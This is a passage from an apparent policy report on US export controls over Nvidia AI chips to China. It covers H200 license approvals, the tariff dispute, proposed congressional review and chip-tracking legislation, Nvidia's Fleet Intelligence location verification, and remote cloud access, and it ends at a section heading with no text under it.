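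The 15 percent payment had a weak legal basis. The 2018 export control law bars the government from charging a fee for considering a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors later in August that the government had published no regulation to collect the money. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, which left the government little to collect.

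On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 percent. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times that of the H20. Trump said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing, and he excluded Blackwell chips and their successors.

BIS turned the announcement into its January 2026 rule on case-by-case review. Besides the limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, the rule sets several conditions:

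- American customers can buy the same chip, and the Chinese orders will not delay theirs or use foundry capacity they need.
- Total shipments of the chip to China stay within half the volume sold for use in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips to confirm their performance.
- The buyer screens its own customers and does not put the chips to military or intelligence use.

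BIS can check the first three conditions because they concern things that happen largely in the United States, but the last depends on what a Chinese company does after delivery. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, argues that the safeguards will not keep the chips from China's military or stop its AI industry from catching up. According to Lawfare, he thinks the only sensible policy is to sell China no AI chips.

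### One shipment from Taiwan to China

An H200 bound for China starts at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chip goes there first. When it enters the United States, the importer pays a tariff of 25 percent of its value, which would be $7,500 if the chip were worth $30,000.

The laboratory then tests the chip, and the exporter sends it to the buyer named on the BIS license. The Chinese government must also approve the chip's entry at the border. Some chips go to an intermediary in China that builds them into servers for the final customer.

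The tariff exempts chips imported for American data centers, research and several other uses. It therefore applies to H200s on their way to China but usually not to those that stay in American data centers.

### How many chips China received

The approvals became public on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released license records under the 2018 Act. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Mark's financial blog post *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (2026) puts the number of H200s among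 them at 579,868. The other 300,000 were presumably AMD chips.

An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the number of H200s approved for sale is not far below Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. If the smuggled chips made up a third of China's AI computing power, the licensed H200s would have added almost 30 percent to the country's total.

The records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center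 revenue in the quarter that ended that month, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). More buyers were getting licenses at the time, but Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) found that few chips were being delivered.

Beijing was at least part of the reason. In August it allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, under import licenses it grants case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. This would give Chinese companies more computing power abroad while leaving most of the home market to Chinese chipmakers.

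Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by early December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which gives no reason for the halt. Nvidia had little revenue to lose, since Beijing was admitting so few chips, and it had a strong political reason to stop once Congress began to examine its Chinese customers in November. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter.

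### Buyers with military ties or empty offices

BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's purchasing and does not bar exports, so the approvals were lawful. Inquisitr reports that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. But the Commerce Department was licensing large sales to companies that the Defense Department suspected, or would soon suspect, of helping China's military.

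BIS's decision to let New Matrix, a Beijing company, build H200s into servers is harder to defend. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) says the New York Times reported in November that the company's office was empty and that it had ties to Wise Road, a Chinese investment firm that the United States has blacklisted. New Matrix was 17 months old, and its website listed no employees, vacancies or corporate history. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that it was one of two approved companies with empty offices or unknown addresses, and also reports links to sanctioned military suppliers.

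A new company with no public profile can have an innocent purpose, such as serving a single large customer. But a server assembler physically handles the chips, so it could divert them even if the customer named on the license is honest. BIS could have found the empty office by visiting before the approval, but it rarely makes such visits. No public record shows how many chips New Matrix was due to handle, or whether it received any.

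### The charge that the tariff is an export tax

Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two tax committees, included these buyers in the investigation they announced on November 12. In their letter to Lutnick, which the Senate Committee on Finance published, they call some of the companies "cutouts" and say the approvals show a "profound lack of due diligence." They also question Trump's motives, writing that he approved the H200 sales after reportedly learning of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, and after Nvidia and Jensen Huang had directed at least $26 million toward Trump's personal priorities.

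Wyden and Neal argue that Trump's tariff on H200s violates the constitutional rule that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president act against imports that threaten national security. Wyden and Neal say he used the law to tax exports. The H200s enter the United States only because the government requires it, and then go to China.

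The exemptions strengthen this argument. If the imported chips themselves threatened national security, it would be odd to exempt those that stay in the United States and tax those that leave. In 1998 the Supreme Court also rejected the government's claim that a harbor charge on exported cargo was a user fee, and struck the charge down.

The government's best answer is that customs collects the tariff when a foreign product enters the country, before any export begins, and that Congress has always been able to tax imports. No court has ruled on the arrangement. The importer that pays the tariff would have the clearest right to sue. But Nvidia wants the sales to be allowed, and a successful lawsuit might end its permission to sell as well as the tariff.

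The letter asks the Commerce Department only to preserve records, including a report on semiconductor imports that Lutnick allegedly sent to Trump on December 22, 2025. Wyden will have more power in January 2027, when he becomes chairman of the Finance Committee. He and Elizabeth Warren, who will take over the Banking Committee, widened the inquiry on December 2. In their letter to Huang (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), they ask whether Nvidia's tax filings described sales as Singaporean when the revenue came from elsewhere, including China.

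Nvidia reported more than $23 billion of revenue from Singapore, 18 percent of its total, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and said that products shipped there almost always went on elsewhere. The next year it began to sort revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which it said gave a better picture of its business, and Singapore no longer appeared in the table. The letter also says that Megaspeed acquired nearly $12 billion of Nvidia's chips between March 2024 and June 2025, far more than the $4.6 billion of imports that Bloomberg reported.

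### The administration's defense

The administration mainly argues that selling older chips protects American leadership in AI, because Chinese companies keep using American technology and Nvidia keeps the revenue. It also points out that the strongest chips remain off limits, and Kessler told Congress in July that the quantities delivered were trivial. But Beijing's import limits did more than American policy to keep those quantities low, and BIS had approved enough chips to make a large difference. Senators plan to question Lutnick about the sales, according to AP's *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

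### Which chips the Act would ban

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, leads the Senate version and got it into the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act follows the GAIN AI Act, a similar measure that failed in 2025.

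The newest version is in the House's final defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), dated December 8. It would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). It would also make the Commerce Department require a license for remote access to AI chips, McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld for *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

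BIS already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, but it could change that policy by issuing a new rule without advance notice. The Act would prevent that for 18 months. If it becomes law in December 2026, the ban will expire in mid-2028, while Trump is still in office. Blackwell will be more than three years old by then, and the administration could make the same argument for selling it that it now makes for the H200.

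Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered detailed definitions on June 27. Negotiators have since changed the Act, notably by adding the 18-month term, so the final thresholds may differ. Under the June amendment, BIS must never license "restricted" chips for a country of concern, but it may license "covered" chips after telling Congress. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any other country under a US arms embargo that the State Department adds to the list.

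A chip is restricted if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 21,000 or its performance density is at least 21. The density test catches cut-down versions of powerful chips. A third test restricts chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, at the much lower thresholds of the 2023 rule. Nvidia therefore could not sell China a new chip with a TPP just below 21,000, but a new chip as weak as the H20 would avoid the ban and go to Congress for review.

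| Chip | TPP | Treatment in the June amendment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Congress reviews the sale | Memory bandwidth above 1,400 gigabytes per second |
| H200 | 15,832 | Congress reviews the sale | TPP above 4,800, density about 19 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Ban | TPP above 21,000 |
| A new chip half as powerful as the H200 | 7,916 | Ban | First marketed after January 1, 2026 |

The amendment leaves out ordinary central processors and chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers. Like current policy, it covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It would also exempt some American cloud companies from license requirements when they install their own chips in most other countries. To qualify, a company would have to keep most of its computing power in the United States, know its customers, pass annual checks and have no more than 10 percent Chinese or other restricted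 ownership.

Two other clauses would have stopped sales immediately. One cancels every existing license for covered chips to countries of concern. The other requires BIS to reject all new applications within one business day, until two weeks after the Commerce Department gives Congress a national AI strategy. News reports on the December bill mention neither clause. The second would matter most if it survived, because the department could prolong the freeze by delaying the strategy.

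### What happens in the 30-day window

At least 30 days before approving a license for a covered chip, BIS would send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application and the proposed license. The June amendment doubles the period to 60 days for submissions between July 10 and September 7, when Congress takes its summer break. The committees would see the number of chips, the end user, the conditions and the analysis behind four certifications. BIS would have to certify that the sale:

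- has enforceable safeguards against helping a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities
- will not harm the US defense industry or leave American buyers short of chips
- will not reduce America's lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power
- will not harm national security.

These certifications may block more sales than Congress could. The first requires BIS to state that the government has no information indicating that the end user has supported, or will support, those capabilities. BIS could hardly say that about Tencent or Alibaba while the Pentagon lists both as military companies. The third is difficult to make for any large order, because every chip sent to China narrows the gap a little. An administration determined to sell could argue that a small change does no harm, and the amendment gives no one an explicit right to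 challenge a certification in court.

To stop a sale, both chambers would have to pass a joint resolution that became law before the window closed. The resolution may name the end user and describe the chips and their quantity, but may not reveal anything else from the license file.

### Arms sales and the veto

Sponsors present the Act as an extension of how Congress reviews arms sales. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would apply the same process Congress has used since 1976. The basic mechanism is the same, but the June amendment leaves out several parts of the arms sales law.

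| | Arms sales | Chip sales under the June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that Congress reviews | Those above set dollar values | Every license for a covered chip to a country of concern |
| Notice | 15 days for close allies, 30 for others | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Way to block a sale | Joint resolution | Joint resolution |
| Fast track to a vote | Yes | None |
| Emergency waiver for the president | Yes | None |

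Congress loses more from the lack of a fast track than it gains from the lack of a waiver. Under the arms sales law, a senator can force a vote on a resolution even if party leaders oppose it. Without that rule, leaders can let 30 days pass without scheduling a vote, and in the Senate 41 members can usually block a vote.

A joint resolution also goes to the president, whose own administration proposed the sale. If he vetoes it, overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators can sustain the veto. For arms sales, Congress originally gave itself a stronger tool, a resolution that took effect without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use such resolutions, and lawmakers switched to joint resolutions. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution. In 1986 the Senate came within one vote of overriding President Reagan's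 veto of a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate fell well short of overriding any of the vetoes.

The chip procedure also gives Congress little time. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. Congress would therefore have to pass it within about 18 days to be sure of a decision inside the 30-day window, and even sooner to leave time for an override. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against the sale later, but the chips might already have left.

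Advance notice could be more useful than the power to block. Congress and the public learned about New Matrix months after BIS had approved it. Under the Act, committee staff could have looked into the company while the license was pending, and an administration might drop a buyer rather than defend it in public. Much of Congress's influence over arms sales comes from an informal practice: administrations consult committee leaders first and often wait if they object. The June amendment does not create such a practice for chips, but regular notices would give chairmen a chance to build one.

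### Whether older chips keep China dependent

Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers tied to American technology. Most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. If China can buy H200s, its programmers have less reason to switch, Huawei loses customers whose orders would pay for better chips, and Nvidia earns money for research. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, opposes the chip measures because he thinks they would harm the American industry.

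Opponents of the sales see computing power as America's clearest advantage. An April statement by FDD Action (2026) quotes a Chinese view that America's computing resources may be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours," or ten to a hundred times larger. Selling H200s would shrink that lead by giving China chips it cannot yet make in sufficient numbers. Scissors and Wong (2026) say in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

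The two sides disagree mainly about what limits Chinese chipmakers. If Huawei could make many more chips but lacks customers, each H200 sold to China might replace a Chinese chip and slow a rival's growth. But if Huawei already sells everything its foundries can produce, each H200 adds to China's computing power. Chinese foundries have had trouble making enough advanced chips without the best foreign equipment, which supports the opponents' view for the next few years. Over a longer period, lost sales could still leave Huawei with less money to invest.

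Events since 2025 have weakened the dependence argument. It relies on Chinese companies being able to buy as many American chips as they want, but Beijing decides how many enter the country. It can admit enough to ease a shortage and keep the rest of the market for Chinese firms. Washington has also made Nvidia an unreliable supplier by repeatedly changing its rules, so a Chinese developer would be rash to depend on the company even if Beijing allowed it. The opponents' fear has not come true either, because so few licensed chips arrived.

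The June amendment would require the Commerce Department to formally determine, in its AI strategy, whether China would stop or reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. The department would also have to estimate what Chinese AI could achieve with only domestic chips and equipment. It would write the strategy with other agencies and the Director of National Intelligence, but it has already based its policy on one of the possible conclusions.

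## Tracking chips after they are sold

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether American AI chips sent abroad have ended up in China. The department now relies mostly on documents and occasional visits to learn where chips go after delivery. The Act is in the House's final defense bill of December 8, 2026, and The Business Times reported the next day that Congress was on track to pass new export controls within days. Nvidia has said it will require some foreign customers to use tracking software.

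### What the Chip Security Act would require

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The first Senate version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, meaning any method of checking that an exported chip is still where its seller said it would be. A House committee later approved a substitute text 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

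Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, filed a newer, detailed version as an amendment to the defense bill on June 28, 2026. The amendment gives the department more time and more choice of methods. Negotiators may have changed some details since then, but in December Faisal described the same basic requirement, that advanced chips shipped abroad be subject to location tracking or inventory monitoring.

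| Deadline after the Act becomes law | What Commerce must do | Date if that happens in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Tell Congress which methods it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations | September 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule and begin requiring the checks | December 2027 |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess whether the methods need improvement | From December 2028 |

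The June text covers chips under entry 3A090 of the export regulations, computers that contain them, and closely related products, but only if they are meant for data centers. That would include Nvidia's H200 and B200 but not gaming cards, ordinary central processors or network switches. The requirement applies to exports to every country, including allies, though the Commerce Department may set lighter checks for places and companies where it sees less risk of diversion.

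Foundries such as TSMC would not have to build in the checks unless they also designed the chips. The duty would probably fall on designers such as Nvidia and AMD, but the regulations would specify exactly who must comply. The Commerce Department could also demand information from anyone who sells, distributes or guards the chips, and use it to keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. If police later found a chip in Shenzhen, investigators could look up its last known owner.

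Reporting requirements are less certain. The final rule "may include" a duty to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when a check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the tracking. If BIS left out this duty, a company that learned its chips had disappeared would have no obligation under the Act to tell anyone. Breaking any rule that BIS did write would carry the same penalties as other export violations.

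The June text also has a gap, because it imposes no requirements on chips inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas businessman who pleaded guilty to smuggling, told his supplier that the end user was American, so his order would have been exempt at the time of sale. The Act would have covered his later shipments abroad, but a smuggler who already hides an export from customs won't submit the chips for tracking. The Act would work better against the scheme alleged in the Super Micro case, in which a foreign company openly received the servers before they went to China.

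The requirements would also not apply to chips already abroad until someone re-exported them or transferred them to a new user. The Commerce Department could waive the requirements altogether if it found, among other things, that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis, but Congress would have no vote on the waiver.

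### Inspections, attestations and signals

The June text names three acceptable methods and lets the Commerce Department approve others. BIS could require one method in Malaysia and another in Germany, or combine methods.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the data center | Missing or fake machines | Movement between visits | Staff and travel for each site |
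| Company attestation | Losses that the company finds in its own inventory | Losses it conceals or doesn't look for | Inventory checks and tight control of the chips |
| Signal from the chip | A chip that answers too slowly or stops answering | Who is using the chip | Software, servers and investigation of false alarms |

The cost of inspecting chips depends more on how many sites hold them than on how many chips there are. If a visit costs $10,000 and a chip costs $30,000, one visit adds about 0.5 percent to the cost of 64 chips but about 4 percent to the cost of eight. Annual visits therefore make sense for large data centers but are expensive for small ones.

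In an attestation, a company certifies at regular intervals that all its chips are accounted for. Under the June text, this option is open to companies with US headquarters, their subsidiaries, and others that the Commerce Department considers reliable. An American company must show that it continuously controls the chips, runs them, handles or supervises their repair, and disposes of them itself. An American cloud company that shipped servers to a local partner and left them there could not meet that standard, but one with its own data center in Malaysia probably could at little extra cost, since it needs an inventory anyway.

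The third method is a signal from the chip, which the June text calls "ping-based location verification." A server in a known place sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. The checks could run every day at little cost. If each server cost $500 a month to rent, a network of 100 would cost $600,000 a year, the price of about 20 chips at $30,000 each. Developing and securing the software and following up on chips that don't respond would add to the cost.

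These are illustrative figures. The June text tells the Commerce Department to analyze the real costs before it chooses a method.

### How a reply limits where a chip can be

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. A server that times a reply is measuring the trip to the chip and back, so the greatest possible distance to the chip is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{200 \text{ km/ms} \times \text{round-trip time}}{2}$$

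Light travels through fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta but not in China, because even Hainan, the island at China's southern edge, is almost 2,000 km away. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light does in fiber, so a cautious operator could use a limit of 1,500 km, which still rules out Hainan.

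The limit works because a signal can be delayed but cannot travel faster than light, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer. If someone moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km away, a signal sent from Singapore over fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds to reach it and return, and no software on the chip could shorten that.

A slow reply is harder to interpret because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes time to compute a response. A chip in Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so its reply would take at least 3 milliseconds. A real reply might take 8, which would show only that the chip is within 800 km of Singapore. A 30-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen, or from Bangkok over a congested network. A reply that slow justifies another check but doesn't show that anyone smuggled the chip.

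If a server in Kuala Lumpur got a reply from a chip in 1 millisecond, the chip would have to be within 100 km of it. Using several servers narrows the area to where the circles around them overlap. Borders are easiest to check when they are far from the server. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a move across the border.

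The server must also verify that the right chip answered. It can send a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and the signature shows that the answer came from that key. The check is reliable only if the key and the server are both secure, which is why the June text calls for a "trusted" server.

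Even a perfect system of this kind could not give a chip's address. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. Two data centers in the same city could therefore be indistinguishable to the system. This is less of a problem for detecting chips on their way to China than for detecting a transfer from a permitted company to a forbidden one nearby. The signal also can't show whether a Chinese customer is renting the chip over the internet.

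Wccftech reports that Nvidia has privately demonstrated its own technology for identifying the country where a chip is running. But the company has not released test results showing how often the technology places a chip in the wrong country or misses one that has moved. The 20-mile figure describes accuracy under good conditions, so it doesn't establish either error rate.

The rate of false alarms may matter more than the average error. If a system checked 100,000 chips once a day and 0.1 percent failed to respond for innocent reasons, it would produce 100 alerts a day, or 36,500 a year. That is about 20 times the number of end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025. Companies would have to resolve nearly all the alerts themselves before BIS saw them, so the repair period in the June text is sensible.

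### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tracking tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, which it presented mainly as a way for data center operators to manage their machines. A small program on each server sends data to Nvidia's cloud service, and operators see the condition and use of their chips on a dashboard. The software is free and open source, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

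Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from server data and the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. NVIDIA offers this check on its Blackwell chips and their successors, Vera Rubin. The software also runs on Hopper chips such as the H200, but without the cryptographic check, so its reports about them are easier to fake. Hopper chips make up much of what smugglers have allegedly sent to China.

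At first, customers could choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence, which might limit its use against smugglers, who have no reason to install it (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). Nvidia then reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program to become official partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had also cut its list of authorized customers in Asia by more than half after sending inspectors and calling customers to check that their businesses were real (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*).

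On November 30, 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed did. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center chips and that the company would keep inspecting customers' sites. Nvidia sells millions of such chips a year, so the tool covers only a small share of them.

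Voltgrid News noted that the announcement gave no start date, list of covered chips, or consequences for customers that refused. The announcement also did not specify whether BIS would see any data outside an audit. Without such access, BIS could go months without knowing that some of a compliant customer's chips had stopped reporting.

Martin found one seller that was open to the software, International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional base in Malaysia. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president there, said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence "by all means" if promising to do so would help it get the licenses that sales to Malaysia have generally needed since November. He also worried that the new rules would slow sales to honest customers who had already passed background checks.

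### How a voluntary scheme differs from a legal duty

Nvidia can act faster than the government because it can change its terms of sale immediately, while the Chip Security Act probably wouldn't take effect until late 2027. It also knows its own chips well and can stop supplying a customer who refuses tracking, which is a serious threat to a cloud company that depends on those chips.

But Nvidia can also drop the requirement, exempt a favored customer or decide that a discrepancy is too small to investigate, as Teter's testimony about 50 missing Blackwell chips suggested. If a law imposed the requirement, officials could decide how large a discrepancy must be to warrant an investigation, and they would have less reason than Nvidia to protect a sale.

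The Act would also apply to companies that Nvidia's requirement leaves out. That requirement covers only foreign neoclouds, so it excludes a foreign manufacturer or university that buys servers for its own use. Nvidia also can't set rules for AMD's customers. A resold chip may end up with a buyer who never agreed to Nvidia's terms, but the Act would apply whenever a covered chip crossed another border or changed hands within a foreign country.

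The main advantage of a legal duty is that every foreign data center would have to account for its chips, so a chip that stopped responding would stand out. If only some customers use the software, Nvidia can't tell a smuggled chip from one whose owner never installed it. This advantage depends on BIS including the reporting duty in its final rule, because an unexplained failure to respond is of little use if only the seller knows about it.

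### The dispute over feasibility

The lawmakers who introduced the Chip Security Act said the technology it would require already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the Act, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

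Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody has independently confirmed his account of the conversations. But Nvidia's behavior supports him. Three months before the association called tracking untested, Nvidia had announced software that could locate chips, and it now requires some customers to use it. Although the association called tracking "infeasible," Nvidia evidently thinks it can track chips in data centers that cooperate.

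The association's argument is stronger for customers who don't cooperate. Someone with physical control of a chip can keep it offline, interfere with its software or try to have another machine respond in its place. Voltgrid News reports a warning that an adversary with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location. Fleet Intelligence has so far run mostly for customers who chose to install it, so its use on 100,000 chips is weak evidence that it can resist deception by a chip's owner.

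The June text addresses part of the objection by requiring only techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. It also allows physical inspections, which BIS and Nvidia already carry out, so the Commerce Department could settle for those if officials decide that signals are not ready. Senator Elizabeth Warren has described the goal more ambitiously, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged."

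Tracking can be useful even if some smugglers evade it. A dealer in Shenzhen might be able to disguise a few dozen chips, but an owner who had to disguise thousands every day would face much higher costs and more chances to make a mistake. Inspectors could visit the sites whose chips had stopped responding instead of choosing sites haphazardly. The fake servers in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled people, but non-working replicas would fail a check that requires a chip to sign a random number.

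### Security flaws, remote shutdown and foreign trust

Any software that reports on a chip gives attackers another possible way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed chip security act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that the United States would also be at risk because American companies and agencies use the same chips. A hacker who found a flaw in the tracking system could locate chips in sensitive military or business systems, or disable them.

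The group was criticizing the earlier Senate bill, which directed the Departments of Commerce and Defense to study ways to change how diverted chips function, which could include shutting them down. The June text, by contrast, says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that restricts where a chip can operate, or anything that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. It also doesn't direct the department to require physical changes to the hardware.

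These clauses limit what the Act requires, but they don't ban shutdown mechanisms. The Commerce Department would keep its powers under the 2018 export control law, and the later assessments must cover ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips. A suspicious foreign customer could reasonably conclude that shutdown mechanisms are still possible. A clear ban would be more reassuring, but it would also prevent the United States from switching off chips it knew were in a military laboratory.

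Nvidia opposed an earlier proposal to put tracking devices on its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia says its own tracking software cannot disable the chips. "There is no kill switch," the company told CNBC, in a statement carried by Vietnam Star. A system that only times signed replies doesn't need the ability to control the chip, and outsiders can inspect open-source code for hidden functions. But such software can still contain accidental flaws, whether it is Nvidia's voluntary tool or one required by law.

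China has already used American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking against Nvidia. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator cited those calls when it summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden ways to access or control the chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and later argued publicly that kill switches would be dangerous for everyone who relied on its hardware.

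The regulator published no proof of a backdoor, and Beijing had another motive for the accusation because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The accusation was still awkward for Nvidia, which had to deny that it could control its chips remotely while American politicians were asking for something close to that. Customers in the Persian Gulf or Europe might also hesitate to put hardware that sends data to an American company in a government data center. Some countries' privacy laws could restrict that data, and the June text tells the Commerce Department to take such laws into account.

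Buyers may accept tracking if they get something in return. Under the June text, the department would recommend whether chips with tracking should face looser export controls in some countries. Looser controls would matter most in Southeast Asia, where buyers now wait for licenses. Rudometkin's answer suggests that sellers there would accept tracking on those terms, though a government that already distrusts Washington might still refuse it.

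Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips. A system would verify the license before a chip could connect. This would be much more effective against smuggling than a location report, because a stolen chip without a license would lose much of its value. But whoever issued the licenses could also withhold them, so Nvidia could no longer tell foreign customers that nobody can switch off their chips.

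## Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could usually rent one in another country. Its engineers could send data and instructions over the internet to a data center in Malaysia, for example, and get back a trained AI model or a model's answers. The Commerce Department restricted this practice, known as remote access, in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The House's final defense bill, released on December 8, would make the department require licenses for remote access.

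### Why renting a chip was not an export

The 2018 export control law applies when an item crosses a border or changes its use or user abroad, but a rented chip does not move, and the customer receives only the results of its calculations. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also concluded that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export, as long as the foreigner could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

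This reasoning had an odd result once the chips themselves became the sensitive item. iFlyTek, a Chinese speech recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Shipping A100s to the company required a license, but letting it use them through a cloud provider did not.

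Chinese companies also had a reason to rent advanced chips, because their foreign subsidiaries needed a license to buy them. A subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, could rent H200s from a Malaysian company without one.

### Rules on weapons and military work

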